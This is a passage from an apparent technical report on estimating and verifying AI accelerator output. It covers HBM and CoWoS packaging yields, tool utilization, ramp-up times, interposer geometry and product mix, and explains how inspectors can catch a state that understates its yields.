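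These low figures fit earlier expectations. In late 2025, Zakaria reported that some experts did not expect CXMT's HBM3 yield to pass 40 percent until the second half of 2026. But the evidence is thin. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) says that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume, and that accounts of their progress rest largely on anonymous reporting.

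Even experienced makers can have very low yields when they change the process. TrendForce relayed a report that Samsung's hybrid-bonded HBM4 prototypes had a yield of around 10 percent.

The example's stack yield of 88.6 percent is optimistic compared with Samsung's reported 80 percent, which would correspond to about 98.2 percent per bond in a 12-high stack if bonding caused all the losses. Assuming 99 percent per bond therefore means assuming that the state can stack memory at least as well as the market leaders.

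### Packaging yield

Packaging starts with memory stacks and logic dies that have already passed their own tests, and a failure at this stage usually wastes all the parts in the package. The parts are soldered to a shared interposer, so one bad connection is hard to replace without damaging the rest. Epoch AI treats the logic and memory in a failed package as lost, so it estimates how much of each a chip designer used by dividing the number of finished accelerators by the packaging yield.

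For an accelerator with eight memory stacks, 1,000 package starts use 8,000 good stacks. At a packaging yield of 95 percent, 50 packages fail, which wastes 400 good stacks. At 70 percent, 300 packages fail, which wastes 2,400.

Losses compound inside a package much as they do inside a stack. A package with two logic dies and eight stacks has ten parts to attach. Even if attachment were the only source of loss, the packager would need to attach each part successfully about 99.5 percent of the time to reach a packaging yield of 95 percent.

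TSMC appears to do better than that. Epoch AI uses 95 to 99 percent for CoWoS-S, the mature version with a solid silicon interposer. It assumes a lower yield for CoWoS-L, which had early yield problems that a mask change had resolved by late 2024. TSMC's more recent claims are at the top of Epoch AI's range. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026) reported the company's progress in May. In August, a TSMC vice president said that yields were stable above 98 percent for several AI customers and had reached 99 percent for some, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電先進封裝加速進擊 多家AI客戶良率穩定超過98%* (2026). He was describing packages 5.5 times as large as the biggest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

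Design & Reuse's *TSMC’s HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say*, however, reports that analysts see yield problems in TSMC's packaging of HBM. This may be compatible with TSMC's claim, which covers only "several" customers, since others could be having more trouble.

An inspector should not assume TSMC's yields for a less experienced packager. One published estimate of Huawei's output uses an assumed yield of 70 percent for the Ascend 910C AI accelerator. At that yield, a packager would have to start about 36 percent more packages than at a 95 percent yield to finish the same number of accelerators.

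New designs can fail completely, even at TSMC. *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相* (大原, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that prototypes of Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra did not work because the interposer warped in several directions, and dies and wiring came loose. A second set also failed, and Nvidia dropped the original design. *Behind CoWoS (part 1)* (Ho, 2026) describes a similar crisis in the early days of CoWoS, when thin interposers brought TSMC's yield to zero. Such a flaw affects every package, so a state could have all the right tools and still make no accelerators for months.

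### The example's annual output

The example has a packaging yield of 95 percent. Combining this with the stack yield gives:

| Quantity | Calculation | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks built | 122.6 million bonds ÷ 12 | 10.2 million |
| Good stacks | 10.2 million × 88.6% | 9.06 million |
| Package starts | 9.06 million ÷ 8 | 1.13 million |
| Finished accelerators | 1.13 million × 95% | 1.08 million |

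The invented state can therefore make about 1.08 million accelerators a year, or about 90,000 a month. It has enough interposer wafers for 1.15 million package starts, slightly more than its memory can support, so memory limits its output.

Each year, about 1.16 million memory stacks fail their tests, and about 57,000 packages fail after assembly. The failed packages contain another 453,000 stacks that had passed their tests. Together, these losses amount to 16 percent of the memory that the bonders stack.

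### Why inspectors need to see the scrap

An inspector who counts bonders and takes apart a finished accelerator still can't tell how many stacks or packages failed during production, and companies rarely publish their yields. SK hynix said when discussing its results in October 2026 that HBM4 yields had beaten its target, but the report by 권 and 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*, gives no number. Epoch AI's packaging yields are estimates based on public specifications, analysts and the press.

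Press reports of yield can differ widely. TrendForce's *HBM4 Strategies Diverge* (April 2026) relayed an estimate that Samsung's yield on DRAM dies for HBM4 was below 60 percent. By August, TrendForce had relayed another outlet's report that the yield had passed 80 percent early in the year. Samsung is a listed company with many customers and suppliers who talk to journalists, and outsiders would probably know less about a state trying to hide its production.

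Such a state would have good reason to declare a low yield, since it could keep every good stack it reported as a failure. Suppose the invented state declares a stack yield of 80 percent when the true yield is 88.6 percent. The declaration would be easy to believe, given the reports about Samsung and SK hynix. The state could then hide about 883,000 good stacks a year, enough for about 105,000 finished accelerators if it could package them in secret.

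Understating packaging yield would help the state even more, because the hidden items would be finished accelerators. If the state declared a yield of 90 percent when the true figure was 95 percent, it could hide about 57,000 accelerators a year without a secret packaging line.

Inspectors can catch these lies if they insist on seeing the scrap. Every stack the bonders build should be good, failed or still in progress. To support its claim of an 80 percent yield, the hypothetical state would have to show inspectors 2.04 million failed stacks a year. It has only 1.16 million, so it would be 883,000 short.

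Counting the scrap is not enough, because the state could show inspectors the same failed stacks twice, put good stacks in the scrap bin and take them out later, or pad the count with cheap dummies. Inspectors would need to test or cut open a sample of the scrap to confirm that it contains real memory, and then watch the operator destroy all of it. If the operator destroyed some good stacks by mistake, the check would still work, because nobody could use those stacks in an accelerator.

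Failed packages need the same treatment, because they may contain working parts. Epoch AI counts those parts as lost, which is reasonable for a company with a steady supply of new memory, but a state under export controls may be willing to recover them. SemiAnalysis reported in August 2025 that users in China were desoldering HBM from imported GPU packages to get around export controls. If the invented state could recover every good stack from its failed packages, it would have enough memory for nearly 57,000 more package starts. The real number would be lower because some stacks would not survive removal, but an operator that had written off the packages and kept them would still have the memory.

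Rejects are harder to count because some have legitimate uses. Reuters notes that makers may rework failed chips instead of discarding them, and a maker might sell slower stacks to a customer with less demanding needs. Inspectors would have to track both the reworked stacks and the slower ones. Otherwise a reworked stack could appear in the records once as a failure and again as a success, and a maker could hide the removal of good stacks by reporting a false sale of low-grade ones.

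A plant that threw away its rejects before inspections began cannot use scrap to prove that its yield was as low as its records show. For that period, an inspector would have to consider every plausible yield, from the 20 to 30 percent reported for CXMT to the about 80 percent reported for Samsung and SK hynix.

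## Operating hours, utilization and ramp-up

The bonders in the invented example do productive work for 70 percent of the year, or 6,132 of 8,760 hours. A plant that stopped its bonders every evening, or received them halfway through the year, could make only half as much with the same tools.

### Six states for every hour

Chip plants classify a tool's hours using E10, a standard from the industry association SEMI that divides all of the tool's time into six non-overlapping states. Pomorski, in *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification*, dates the standard to 1986 and calls it one of SEMI's most widely used. The definitions below follow FabTime (2009), which sells software to managers of chip plants. The 70 percent productive share comes from the example, but the split of the other 30 percent is an illustration.

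| State | What the tool is doing | Hours a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | Processing product, including rework | 6,132 | 70% |
| Standby | Ready to run, but short of work, operators or supporting equipment | 876 | 10% |
| Engineering | Running experiments, such as trials of a new process | 350 | 4% |
| Scheduled downtime | Planned maintenance, setup and changes of consumables | 701 | 8% |
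| Unscheduled downtime | Broken down, under repair or waiting for repair | 701 | 8% |
| Non-scheduled | Standing unused during unstaffed shifts and factory shutdowns | 0 | 0% |

Plants can calculate "utilization" from these hours in more than one way. The basic equation divides productive time by all 8,760 hours in the year, which gives 70 percent here. FabTime instead divides it by productive plus standby time, which gives 87.5 percent for the same tool. An inspector who heard "87.5 percent" from the operator and applied it to calendar hours would overestimate output by a quarter. SEMI's standard has separate metrics for total and operational utilization, so the inspector has to ask which hours the operator left out.

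Plant operators also have some discretion over which state they assign to an hour. INFICON's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* recommends recording an hour as downtime if production could not have used the tool, even if engineers were working on it. OPC Foundation's *SystemStateDataType*, a specification for factory vision systems, puts operator training under non-scheduled time, so a plant could appear closed in its records while it is training operators. Rework counts as productive time, although it does not add to the number of stacks.

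A state could quickly turn some standby hours into output. FabTime separates the hours when a tool has no work from the hours when work is waiting but something else is missing. The state can hire more people if bonders are idle for lack of operators, but extra staff will not help if the shortage is of DRAM dies.

### Overall equipment effectiveness

Many plants combine lost hours with other losses in a single number called overall equipment effectiveness (OEE). Technoprobe's *OEE for Test Floor Managers, Engineers and Technicians* (2022) lists its three components as availability, performance and quality. In its simplest form, OEE is the share of time a tool spends producing, times its speed relative to its rated speed, times the share of its output that is good. SEMI defines OEE in a companion standard, E79, which treats some losses differently. For instance, it counts engineering time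 as a loss of operational efficiency rather than availability.

OEE is easy to misuse in an estimate based on tool counts. Suppose the manufacturer rates the example's bonders at 250 dies an hour, so that their actual 200 is 80 percent of the rated speed. With 70 percent productive time and a 99 percent yield per bond, OEE is:

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.99 = 55.4%

The correct calculation multiplies 250 by 55.4 percent, which gives about 139 good bonds per calendar hour. Multiplying 200 by 55.4 percent gives 111, which is 20 percent too low because 200 already reflects the slower speed. Applying the stack yield to the correct figure of 139 would subtract the failed bonds twice.

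*OEE and equipment effectiveness* (2007) notes that the semiconductor industry has accepted overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) as a metric, but that researchers have found problems with its time base and its treatment of rates. A plant that calculates OEE over staffed hours only can close every night and still report the same figure as a plant that never closes.

### Shift patterns

A plant that runs two eight-hour shifts five days a week staffs its tools for 80 of the week's 168 hours. Running around the clock would provide 2.1 times as many hours from the same tools. If the invented state's bonders ran 80 hours a week and were productive for 70 percent of that time, their utilization would be 33 percent, and they would supply memory for about 512,000 finished accelerators a year instead of 1.08 million.

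The true ratio could be smaller, because a two-shift plant can do maintenance and experiments at night. If it moved all the scheduled downtime and engineering time in the table outside its shifts, its bonders would be productive for 82 percent of the 80 hours. Running around the clock would then produce only about 1.8 times as much.

The example's 70 percent utilization also has implications for staffing. It requires almost 118 productive hours a week, far more than two shifts on five days can provide. Three shifts on five days would provide 120 hours, leaving only about two hours a week for all repairs, setup and delays. The invented state must therefore be running its bonders at weekends.

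Packaging plants and memory makers do not seem to publish their shift patterns or tool utilization. The nearest evidence is the share of the industry's quoted capacity that customers used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. As TSMC expanded, their share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025.

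Epoch AI warns that the other 14 to 17 percent includes use by other customers, parts held in stock and errors in the estimates, as well as idle capacity. The 99 percent figure is especially uncertain, because estimated demand was so close to estimated supply that demand exceeded supply in many of Epoch AI's simulations.

Using 99 percent of capacity also does not mean running tools for 99 percent of all hours. A capacity quoted in wafers a month presumably already allows for maintenance and routine delays, so an inspector who multiplied it by 70 percent would subtract that lost time twice. For the same reason, the 70 percent in the example applies to the bonders but not to the supply of 6,000 interposer wafers a month.

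High demand gives owners a reason to run their tools day and night. TSMC's chief executive described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). SK hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make in 2025. But some lines can be idle even in a tight market. Epoch AI cites industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia needed for its newer chips, remained scarce.

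### How long new tools take to start producing

A new bonder adds no output until it has been delivered, installed and qualified, which means the plant has shown that the tool can make parts that meet the specification. Output then rises as staff learn to run the tool faster, with fewer stoppages and failed parts.

For established makers, delivery is the best-documented step. SK hynix's June 2026 order from Hanmi allowed about three months for delivery, according to The Korea Herald. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives longer lead times, at least seven to nine months, for TSMC's CoWoS equipment.

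Established makers say little about how long installation and qualification take, but one case suggests that the whole process can be slow. SK hynix ordered bonders from ASMPT in autumn 2024 and reportedly struggled with them at first. If the later report of success concerns the same machines, they took roughly 10 to 14 months to go from order to useful production.

A company new to HBM usually needs longer to ramp up. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* estimates that it takes at least one year, and more likely two, to go from acquiring HBM tools to mass production with decent yields. CXMT began acquiring these tools in 2024. The article also relays a claim that CXMT was already mass-producing HBM2, an older generation, but this is hard to reconcile with the later assessment that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume.

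CXMT had aimed to begin mass production of its next product, HBM3, in the first half of 2026, but fell behind schedule. In April, ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that CXMT was still ordering materials and parts in sample quantities, and an industry source doubted that mass production would start that year. Those orders were a better guide to output than the presence of tools, because a plant cannot make stacks in volume without enough materials.

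In October, Reuters reported that CXMT expected to start limited production of the newer HBM3E within two months. The company had begun developing it as early as 2024. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says Chinese chip designers could use it in commercial products in 2027. On that schedule, CXMT would take about three years to go from its first HBM tools to regular commercial use, and its yields might still be low.

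Delays extend beyond stacking. CXMT also postponed volume production of DDR5, a standard type of memory for PCs and servers, from around May or June 2025 to the end of that year. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025*, early samples were unstable at about 60°C, so the company had to change the design and make new photomasks, the patterned plates used to print chips. US rules also restrict the maintenance equipment makers can provide for tools that make such chips, according to the article. A plant that has to repair those tools without their makers will probably lose more hours to breakdowns.

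Chinese-made tools could extend the learning period further. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* predicts that yields will improve more slowly if memory makers rely on new equipment from Chinese suppliers, especially without good inspection and testing tools.

Output estimated from a tool count can be far from actual output, as the case of the Chinese chipmaker XMC shows. XMC bought equipment for an HBM line with a capacity of about 3,000 wafers a month, and construction began in February 2024. By late 2026, Tom's Hardware could find no confirmation that the line had produced anything. An inspector who counted its tools and assumed two years of full production would estimate that XMC had made about 72,000 wafers.

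The invented state's output of 1.08 million accelerators a year also depends on all 100 bonders working from the first day. If they instead arrive evenly over the year, the state has an average of 50 bonders and makes about 538,000 accelerators. If each bonder also needs three months of installation and qualification, output falls to about 303,000. An inspector who counted 100 bonders on December 31 and multiplied by a full year's production would get more than three and a half times the actual total.

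Low yield during the learning period can reduce the total even when every tool is present from the start. If the stack yield rose steadily from 30 percent to the example's 88.6 percent over the first year, the state would finish about 720,000 accelerators. The inspector should adjust only the yield term for this. Reducing the productive hours as well would count the same failures twice, unless the tools were also stopping more often.

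### Year-end capacity and a year's output

Published capacity figures can lead to the same mistake. Analysts often report TSMC's monthly wafer capacity at the end of a year, and Epoch AI anchors its estimates to these figures. It uses 35,000 to 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month for the end of 2024 (midpoint 37,500) and 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025 (midpoint 70,000).

Multiplying the second midpoint by twelve gives 840,000 wafers for 2025. But TSMC reached that rate only in December. If capacity grew in a straight line, the monthly average was 53,750 wafers, and the total was:

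12 × (37,500 + 70,000) ÷ 2 = 645,000 wafers

The year-end rate therefore overstates the total by 30 percent. This error is larger than the uncertainty from the anchors, since using both low anchors gives 600,000 wafers and using both high ones gives 690,000.

The mistake would also distort estimates of who used the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or 58.5 percent of the supply. Dividing by 840,000 wafers instead would lower Nvidia's apparent share to 45 percent and greatly overstate the capacity available to others.

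The error is larger when capacity grows faster. The table applies the same calculation to the midpoints for three years. For the end of 2026, it also includes a higher figure of 130,000 wafers a month, from unconfirmed Taiwanese press reports relayed by TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*.

| Year | Wafers a month at start | Wafers a month at end | Total if growth was steady | Total at the year-end rate | Overestimate |
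|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14,500 | 37,500 | 312,000 | 450,000 | 44% |
| 2025 | 37,500 | 70,000 | 645,000 | 840,000 | 30% |
| 2026, Epoch AI | 70,000 | 100,000 | 1,020,000 | 1,200,000 | 18% |
| 2026, TecnoAndroid | 70,000 | 130,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,560,000 | 30% |

In a stockpile estimate, the error accumulates over several years. Assuming steady growth, the total for 2024 and 2025 is 957,000 wafers. Applying the rate from the end of 2025 to both years would give 1.68 million, which is 76 percent too high. An inspector who relied on a visit from the start of 2025 would make the opposite error, estimating only 450,000 wafers for that year, which is 30 percent too low.

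Steady growth is an assumption. If TSMC had added no capacity until July 2025 and then grown steadily to 70,000 wafers a month, it could have processed about 548,000 wafers that year. If it had finished the expansion by the end of June, it could have processed about 743,000. An inspector with delivery dates for individual tools could use the actual schedule instead of assuming steady growth, after allowing for the time needed to qualify the tools.

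### Hours for a ceiling and for a best estimate

An inspector may need both a ceiling, which is the most a set of tools could have made, and a best estimate of what they did make. The ceiling should assume continuous running because a state can add night and weekend shifts without buying any tools. Suppose the invented state declares that it works two shifts on five days, and an inspector uses that schedule to set a ceiling of 512,000 accelerators a year. If the bonders run at the example's 70 percent utilization, the state could exceed that ceiling by about 563,000 accelerators a year.

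If the example's bonders were productive for all 8,760 hours of the year, they could supply memory for 1.54 million finished accelerators. The state has enough interposer wafers for only about 1.09 million, so it could not use all that memory in the same year. It could store the extra stacks and package them later, so the inspector should keep a separate ceiling for memory.

A state might run its bonders almost continuously for a few weeks by postponing maintenance, but over several years it would have to stop them for cleaning, adjustment and repair. An inspector with good evidence that the 16 percent downtime in the illustration is unavoidable could lower the memory ceiling to 1.29 million accelerators a year. Without such evidence, it is safer to assume that the tools run all 8,760 hours a year, because an inspector who sets the ceiling too low could miss a stockpile.

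For a best estimate, the inspector should use the most likely number of productive hours, based on staffing, die deliveries and any tool logs the operator provides. Assuming continuous running would put the example's memory output 43 percent above the true figure, and an honest operator would seem to be hiding enough memory for 461,000 accelerators.

An inspector calculating a ceiling should also assume that each bonder began work on the day it arrived, while a best estimate should allow time for installation and qualification. For the 100 bonders that arrived evenly over a year, the ceiling is enough memory for about 768,000 accelerators. With 70 percent utilization and a three-month delay for each machine, the best estimate is about 303,000.

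## From interposer wafers to packaged accelerators

The invented state's bonders supply enough good memory stacks for 1.13 million package starts a year. A count of interposer wafers gives a second estimate that does not depend on those bonders:

finished accelerators = interposer wafers × packages per interposer wafer × packaging yield

The middle term is easy to get wrong, because it ranges from about 30 down to 4 across recent Nvidia products.

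### How the parts fit on an interposer

Lithography machines can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimeters (858 square millimeters) in one exposure. Packaging engineers call this area a reticle and measure interposers in multiples of it. Designers of large accelerators make their logic dies nearly as large as a reticle. To estimate the size of an interposer, Epoch AI lays out the dies and adds 11 by 11 millimeters for each HBM stack, so three stacks fit along the 33-millimeter edge of a full-size die.

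The H100 is close to this pattern. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes one logic die of 814 square millimeters with six memory sites around it. With three sites on each side of a die 26 millimeters wide, the parts cover 48 by 33 millimeters, or about 1,600 square millimeters. In the 80-gigabyte version, one of the six sites holds a dummy piece of silicon for structural support. Counting all six as memory would overestimate the stacks in each accelerator by a fifth.

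Each of the B200's two logic dies measures about 800 square millimeters, according to Epoch AI. If the dies meet along their long edges, they form a block about 52 millimeters high and 33 wide, with room for four stacks on each side. With the stacks, the layout measures 55 by 52 millimeters, or 2,860 square millimeters. That is 3.3 reticles, the size TrendForce gives for the version of CoWoS that holds up to eight HBM3 stacks. Real interposers need small gaps between the parts, so these layouts are slightly too small.

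### How many interposers fit on a wafer

A 300-millimeter wafer with an unused 3-millimeter rim holds 16 interposers of the B200's size, in three middle rows of four and a row of two at both the top and the bottom. Dividing the wafer's usable area, about 67,900 square millimeters, by the interposer's 2,860 gives an overestimate of 23. A 17th interposer would fit if the manufacturer shifted the middle row sideways by half an interposer, but then a saw could not cut the wafer in straight lines.

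The number of interposers per wafer falls in steps as the interposers get larger. For each count listed, the table gives the largest square interposer that fits that many times on a straight grid, with the same 3-millimeter rim. Counts of 13 and 14 are also possible, at sizes between those in the first two rows.

| Interposers per wafer | Longest side (mm) | Area (mm²) | Reticles |
|---|---|---|---|
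| 16 | 54.6 | 2,980 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 65.7 | 4,320 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 69.3 | 4,800 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 71.3 | 5,080 | 5.9 |
| 7 | 77.4 | 5,980 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 81.5 | 6,650 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 93.0 | 8,640 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 103.9 | 10,800 | 12.6 |

A tiny change in interposer size can therefore have a large effect on output. A wafer fits twelve interposers that are 65.7 millimeters on a side, but only nine that are 65.8 millimeters, a quarter fewer.

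The number of interposers that fit on a wafer also depends on their shape. AMD's MI300 accelerators use an interposer of about 3.5 reticles, or 3,000 square millimeters. A wafer would hold 14 of these if they were square, but 16 if they had the B200's proportions.

Published counts for the largest interposers are lower than this geometry allows. TrendForce's *TSMC Advances Panel-Level Packaging, CoPoS Pilot Line Reportedly Set for June Completion* (2026) cites a Taiwanese press report that a wafer holds seven packages, or in some cases only four, at sizes such as that of Nvidia's 5.5-reticle Rubin. Nine squares of Rubin's area would fit, but with only about half a millimeter to spare on each side. TrendForce's *Rapidus Scales Up Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus's statement that a wafer holds four of its planned eight-reticle interposers. Rapidus gives their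 area as 6,640 square millimeters, and six squares of that area would barely fit.

The lower counts probably allow for gaps between interposers, a wider rim or shapes that are not square. For a best estimate, an inspector should use the published count if there is one. The geometric count is better for an upper limit, since a state short of packaging capacity would have a strong reason to fit extra interposers on each wafer.

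### Packages and stacks for recent accelerators

The table combines these layouts with the number of memory stacks in each product. The counts for the H100, H200, B200, B300 and MI300X come from geometry, and the count for Rubin comes from the press report.

| Accelerator | Interposer area (mm²) | HBM stacks | Packages per wafer | Stacks used per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (80 GB) | 1,600 | 5 | Up to 30 | 150 |
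| H200 | 1,600 | 6 | Up to 30 | 180 |
| B200 and B300 | 2,900 | 8 | 16 | 128 |
| MI300X | 3,000 | 8 | 14 to 16 | 112 to 128 |
| Rubin | 4,700 | 8 | 4 to 7 | 32 to 56 |

Two of the stack counts are inferences. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for five 24-gigabyte stacks but fits in six. For Rubin, SemiAnalysis gives a memory bandwidth of 20.5 terabytes a second and a speed of 10 gigabits a second for each data connection. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections and so supplies 2.56 terabytes a second, which means Rubin needs eight stacks.

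The drop from 30 H100s to 16 B200s per wafer makes the B200 look more wasteful than it is, because a wafer carries 32 logic dies for the B200 and 30 for the H100. For Rubin, which also has two large dies, the figure is at most 14 if the reported count is right.

TSMC plans to produce an even larger, 14-reticle package in 2028, with about ten large logic dies and 20 HBM stacks, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). Only two square interposers of that size would fit on a wafer in a straight grid, so losing one would halve the wafer's output.

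### The example's interposer estimate

The invented state processes 6,000 interposer wafers a month, with 16 packages on each and a packaging yield of 95 percent. Its annual output is therefore:

6,000 × 12 × 16 = 1,152,000 package starts

1,152,000 × 0.95 = 1,094,400 finished accelerators

The memory estimate was 1.08 million accelerators, about 2 percent lower, so neither resource is in large surplus. The state has 72,000 interposer wafers a year and needs about 70,800 to use all its good memory stacks, which leaves about six days' supply unused. Both sets of inputs are invented, so the agreement between the two estimates is not evidence that the method is accurate.

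With so little to spare, small losses could change which part limits output. The calculation assumes all 16 sites on every wafer are usable. The packaging yield does not cover interposers that fail before anyone puts dies on them, because those never become package starts. If one site on each wafer were defective, the state could start only 1.08 million packages a year, and interposers, not memory, would limit its output.

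### Solid silicon, bridges and panels

The conversion is simple for the solid interposers of CoWoS-S, which are cut from silicon wafers. TSMC makes them larger than a reticle by stitching several exposures together. But the silicon is only about 100 micrometers thick, and Patel and colleagues report that large pieces may crack or peel apart during processing. As of 2023, TSMC had not mentioned a CoWoS-S interposer larger than four reticles. One wafer therefore usually provides enough interposers for a dozen or more packages.

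CoWoS-L interposers can be larger than four reticles, and the silicon bridges that carry their densest wiring do not add to their area. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips made of several dies, treats a bridge as "buried" under the dies it connects, so it takes up no surface area. A wafer still holds 16 CoWoS-L interposers of the B200's size.

CoWoS-L uses two kinds of wafer, which makes it difficult to know which to count. The manufacturer cuts the bridges from ordinary silicon wafers, then embeds them in a separate molded wafer that holds the finished interposers. If each package used ten bridges of 50 square millimeters, one silicon wafer could supply bridges for more than 100 packages, while one molded wafer would hold only 16 interposers. Confusing the two would change the estimate by a factor of six or more.

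Inspectors will have to deal with both designs. In a September 2026 forecast reported in UDN's *集邦：隨光罩極限突破 台積電CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年*, TrendForce says Nvidia and AMD already use CoWoS-L for their AI accelerators, while Microsoft's Maia 200 still uses CoWoS-S. It expects Amazon and Microsoft to adopt CoWoS-L in 2027.

Some accelerators may soon need no interposer wafer. Intel's EMIB technology puts the silicon bridge in the package substrate, so it doesn't need a full-size interposer. TrendForce expects Google to adopt a version called EMIB-T in 2027 and says Amazon is testing EMIB. The interposer equation would give zero for a plant that used only EMIB, however many accelerators it made.

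TSMC is also preparing to replace round wafers with square panels. TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* (2026) reports that the company has settled on panels of 310 by 310 millimeters and plans mass production in the second half of 2028. A panel of that size could hold 25 interposers with the B200's dimensions, compared with 16 on a wafer. Rapidus expects to fit 49 of its eight-reticle interposers on a larger, 600-millimeter panel, compared with four on a wafer. Estimating accelerator output from the number of units a plant processed therefore requires knowing the dimensions of those units.

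The estimate also needs to include plants outside TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up* says that SPIL, part of the Taiwanese packaging company ASE, has licensed CoWoS-S and has the equipment to assemble products such as the H100. Other plants could do some of the work with tools they already own. Patel and colleagues noted in 2023 that phone-chip packaging shares steps with CoWoS, including plating, grinding, molding and die placement, and that some spare phone-chip capacity could be switched to CoWoS work.

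### Bonders that place dies on interposers

The machines that put dies on interposers give another way to estimate packaging capacity:

package starts = interposer bonders × placements per hour × productive hours ÷ placements per package

An H100 takes seven placements, including the dummy, and a B200 takes ten. CoWoS-L also requires placing the bridges before molding. If a B200 had ten bridges, its total placements would double, though a different machine might place the bridges.

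Interposer bonders do far fewer operations per accelerator than memory bonders. An accelerator with two logic dies and eight 12-high memory stacks needs 96 memory bonds but only ten placements on the interposer. At equal speed, one interposer bonder could therefore serve almost ten times as many accelerators as one memory bonder.

Hourly rates for the interposer bonders now on sale do not seem to be public, so any conversion has to assume a rate. If the invented state's accelerators have two logic dies and its interposer bonders have the same throughput and utilization as its memory bonders, each machine would make about 1.23 million placements a year, enough for 123,000 package starts. Ten machines could then handle every interposer the state has. If the need to place large dies accurately limited each machine to 50 placements an hour, the state would need 38 machines.

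Interposer bonders are a poor basis for a ceiling because there are so few of them. Failing to count one machine out of ten would lower the estimate by 10%, compared with 1% for one of the 100 memory bonders. A plant could also easily own a few spare interposer bonders, which would make its capacity look much larger than its output.

Hanmi now sells several machines for this step. 조 (2026), reporting from the Semicon Taiwan trade show, lists five models:

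| Model | Type |
|---|---|
| FC Bonder 3.5 | Flip-chip |
| FC Bonder 75 | Flip-chip |
| 2.5D TC Bonder 40 C2S | Thermocompression, chip to substrate |
| 2.5D TC Bonder 40 C2W | Thermocompression, chip to wafer |
| 2.5D TC Bonder 120 | Thermocompression, for large interposers |

Since late 2025, Hanmi has supplied all of these in stages for volume production, except the TC Bonder 120. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported in March that the TC Bonder 40 handles chips of up to 40 by 40 millimeters, large enough for any single logic die. Foundries in China and Taiwan had asked for the new machines, and Hanmi was preparing to deliver them.

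An inspector looking only for thermocompression bonders would miss the two flip-chip models, which can also assemble these packages. The chip-to-substrate model matters because EMIB has no interposer wafer to count, so tools that bond dies directly to a substrate may be the best evidence of how many packages an EMIB plant can assemble.

Purchase records are a weak check on these machines. 이 (2026), in *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보*, reports that a Taiwanese foundry approved Hanmi's bonders for mass production and ordered at least ten. The parties did not disclose the contract, and 이 estimates that its value was just below the threshold of about 28.8 billion won at which Korean rules would have required Hanmi to disclose it. At 200 placements an hour, ten bonders could assemble as many packages as the invented state makes in a year. An order for the interposer bonders on a packaging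 line of that size might therefore never appear in a regulatory filing.

### Why the product mix matters

An inspector can infer little about accelerator output from a count of wafers without knowing what the plant puts on them. A thousand interposer wafers could become 30,000 H100s, 16,000 B200s or between 4,000 and 7,000 Rubins, before packaging losses. Some wafers might not become accelerators, since makers of networking chips and programmable chips also use CoWoS.

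If a plant makes several products, the inspector also needs to know whether each product's share is counted in wafers or in finished packages. Suppose a plant gets 30 H100s or seven Rubins from each wafer. If half the wafers go to each product, the average is 18.5 packages per wafer. If half the finished packages are of each kind, the average is 11.4, because the Rubins take up most of the wafers. A reported "half and half" split could mean either, and the first reading gives an output estimate 63 percent higher than the second.

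The average number of GPUs per wafer does not determine the mix of package sizes. Huanqiu's *瑞银报告:英伟达 2026 年 CoWoS 晶圆需求同比涨 40% 台积电产能难满足* reports that the bank UBS expected Nvidia to need 678,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and to make more than 7.4 million GPUs. That is about 11 GPUs per wafer, between the figures for the B200 and Rubin. With only those two sizes, about 43 percent of the wafers would carry B200-size packages if seven Rubin packages fit on a wafer, and 58 percent if only four did.

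Even that calculation leaves out a third product, the Rubin CPX, a chip for running AI models. UBS expected it to use CoWoS-L as well, and SemiAnalysis reports that it uses a cheaper kind of memory instead of HBM. If UBS is right, each CPX would take up interposer capacity without using any HBM, and an inspector comparing wafers with HBM stacks might wrongly conclude that some memory was missing.

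Plans for a single product can also be uncertain. Before Nvidia dropped its original design for Rubin Ultra, TrendForce relayed rumors of a package with four logic dies and 16 memory stacks, along with a report that foundries were still planning for two dies. A given supply of memory would equip half as many accelerators with 16 stacks each as with eight.

A state could exploit this uncertainty by lying about what it makes. If it declared 1,000 wafers of Rubin-size packages, at seven per wafer, but actually made B200-size packages, it could hide 9,000 package starts. But the true production would use 128,000 memory stacks and the declared production only 56,000, so inspectors who tracked memory separately would find a gap of 72,000.

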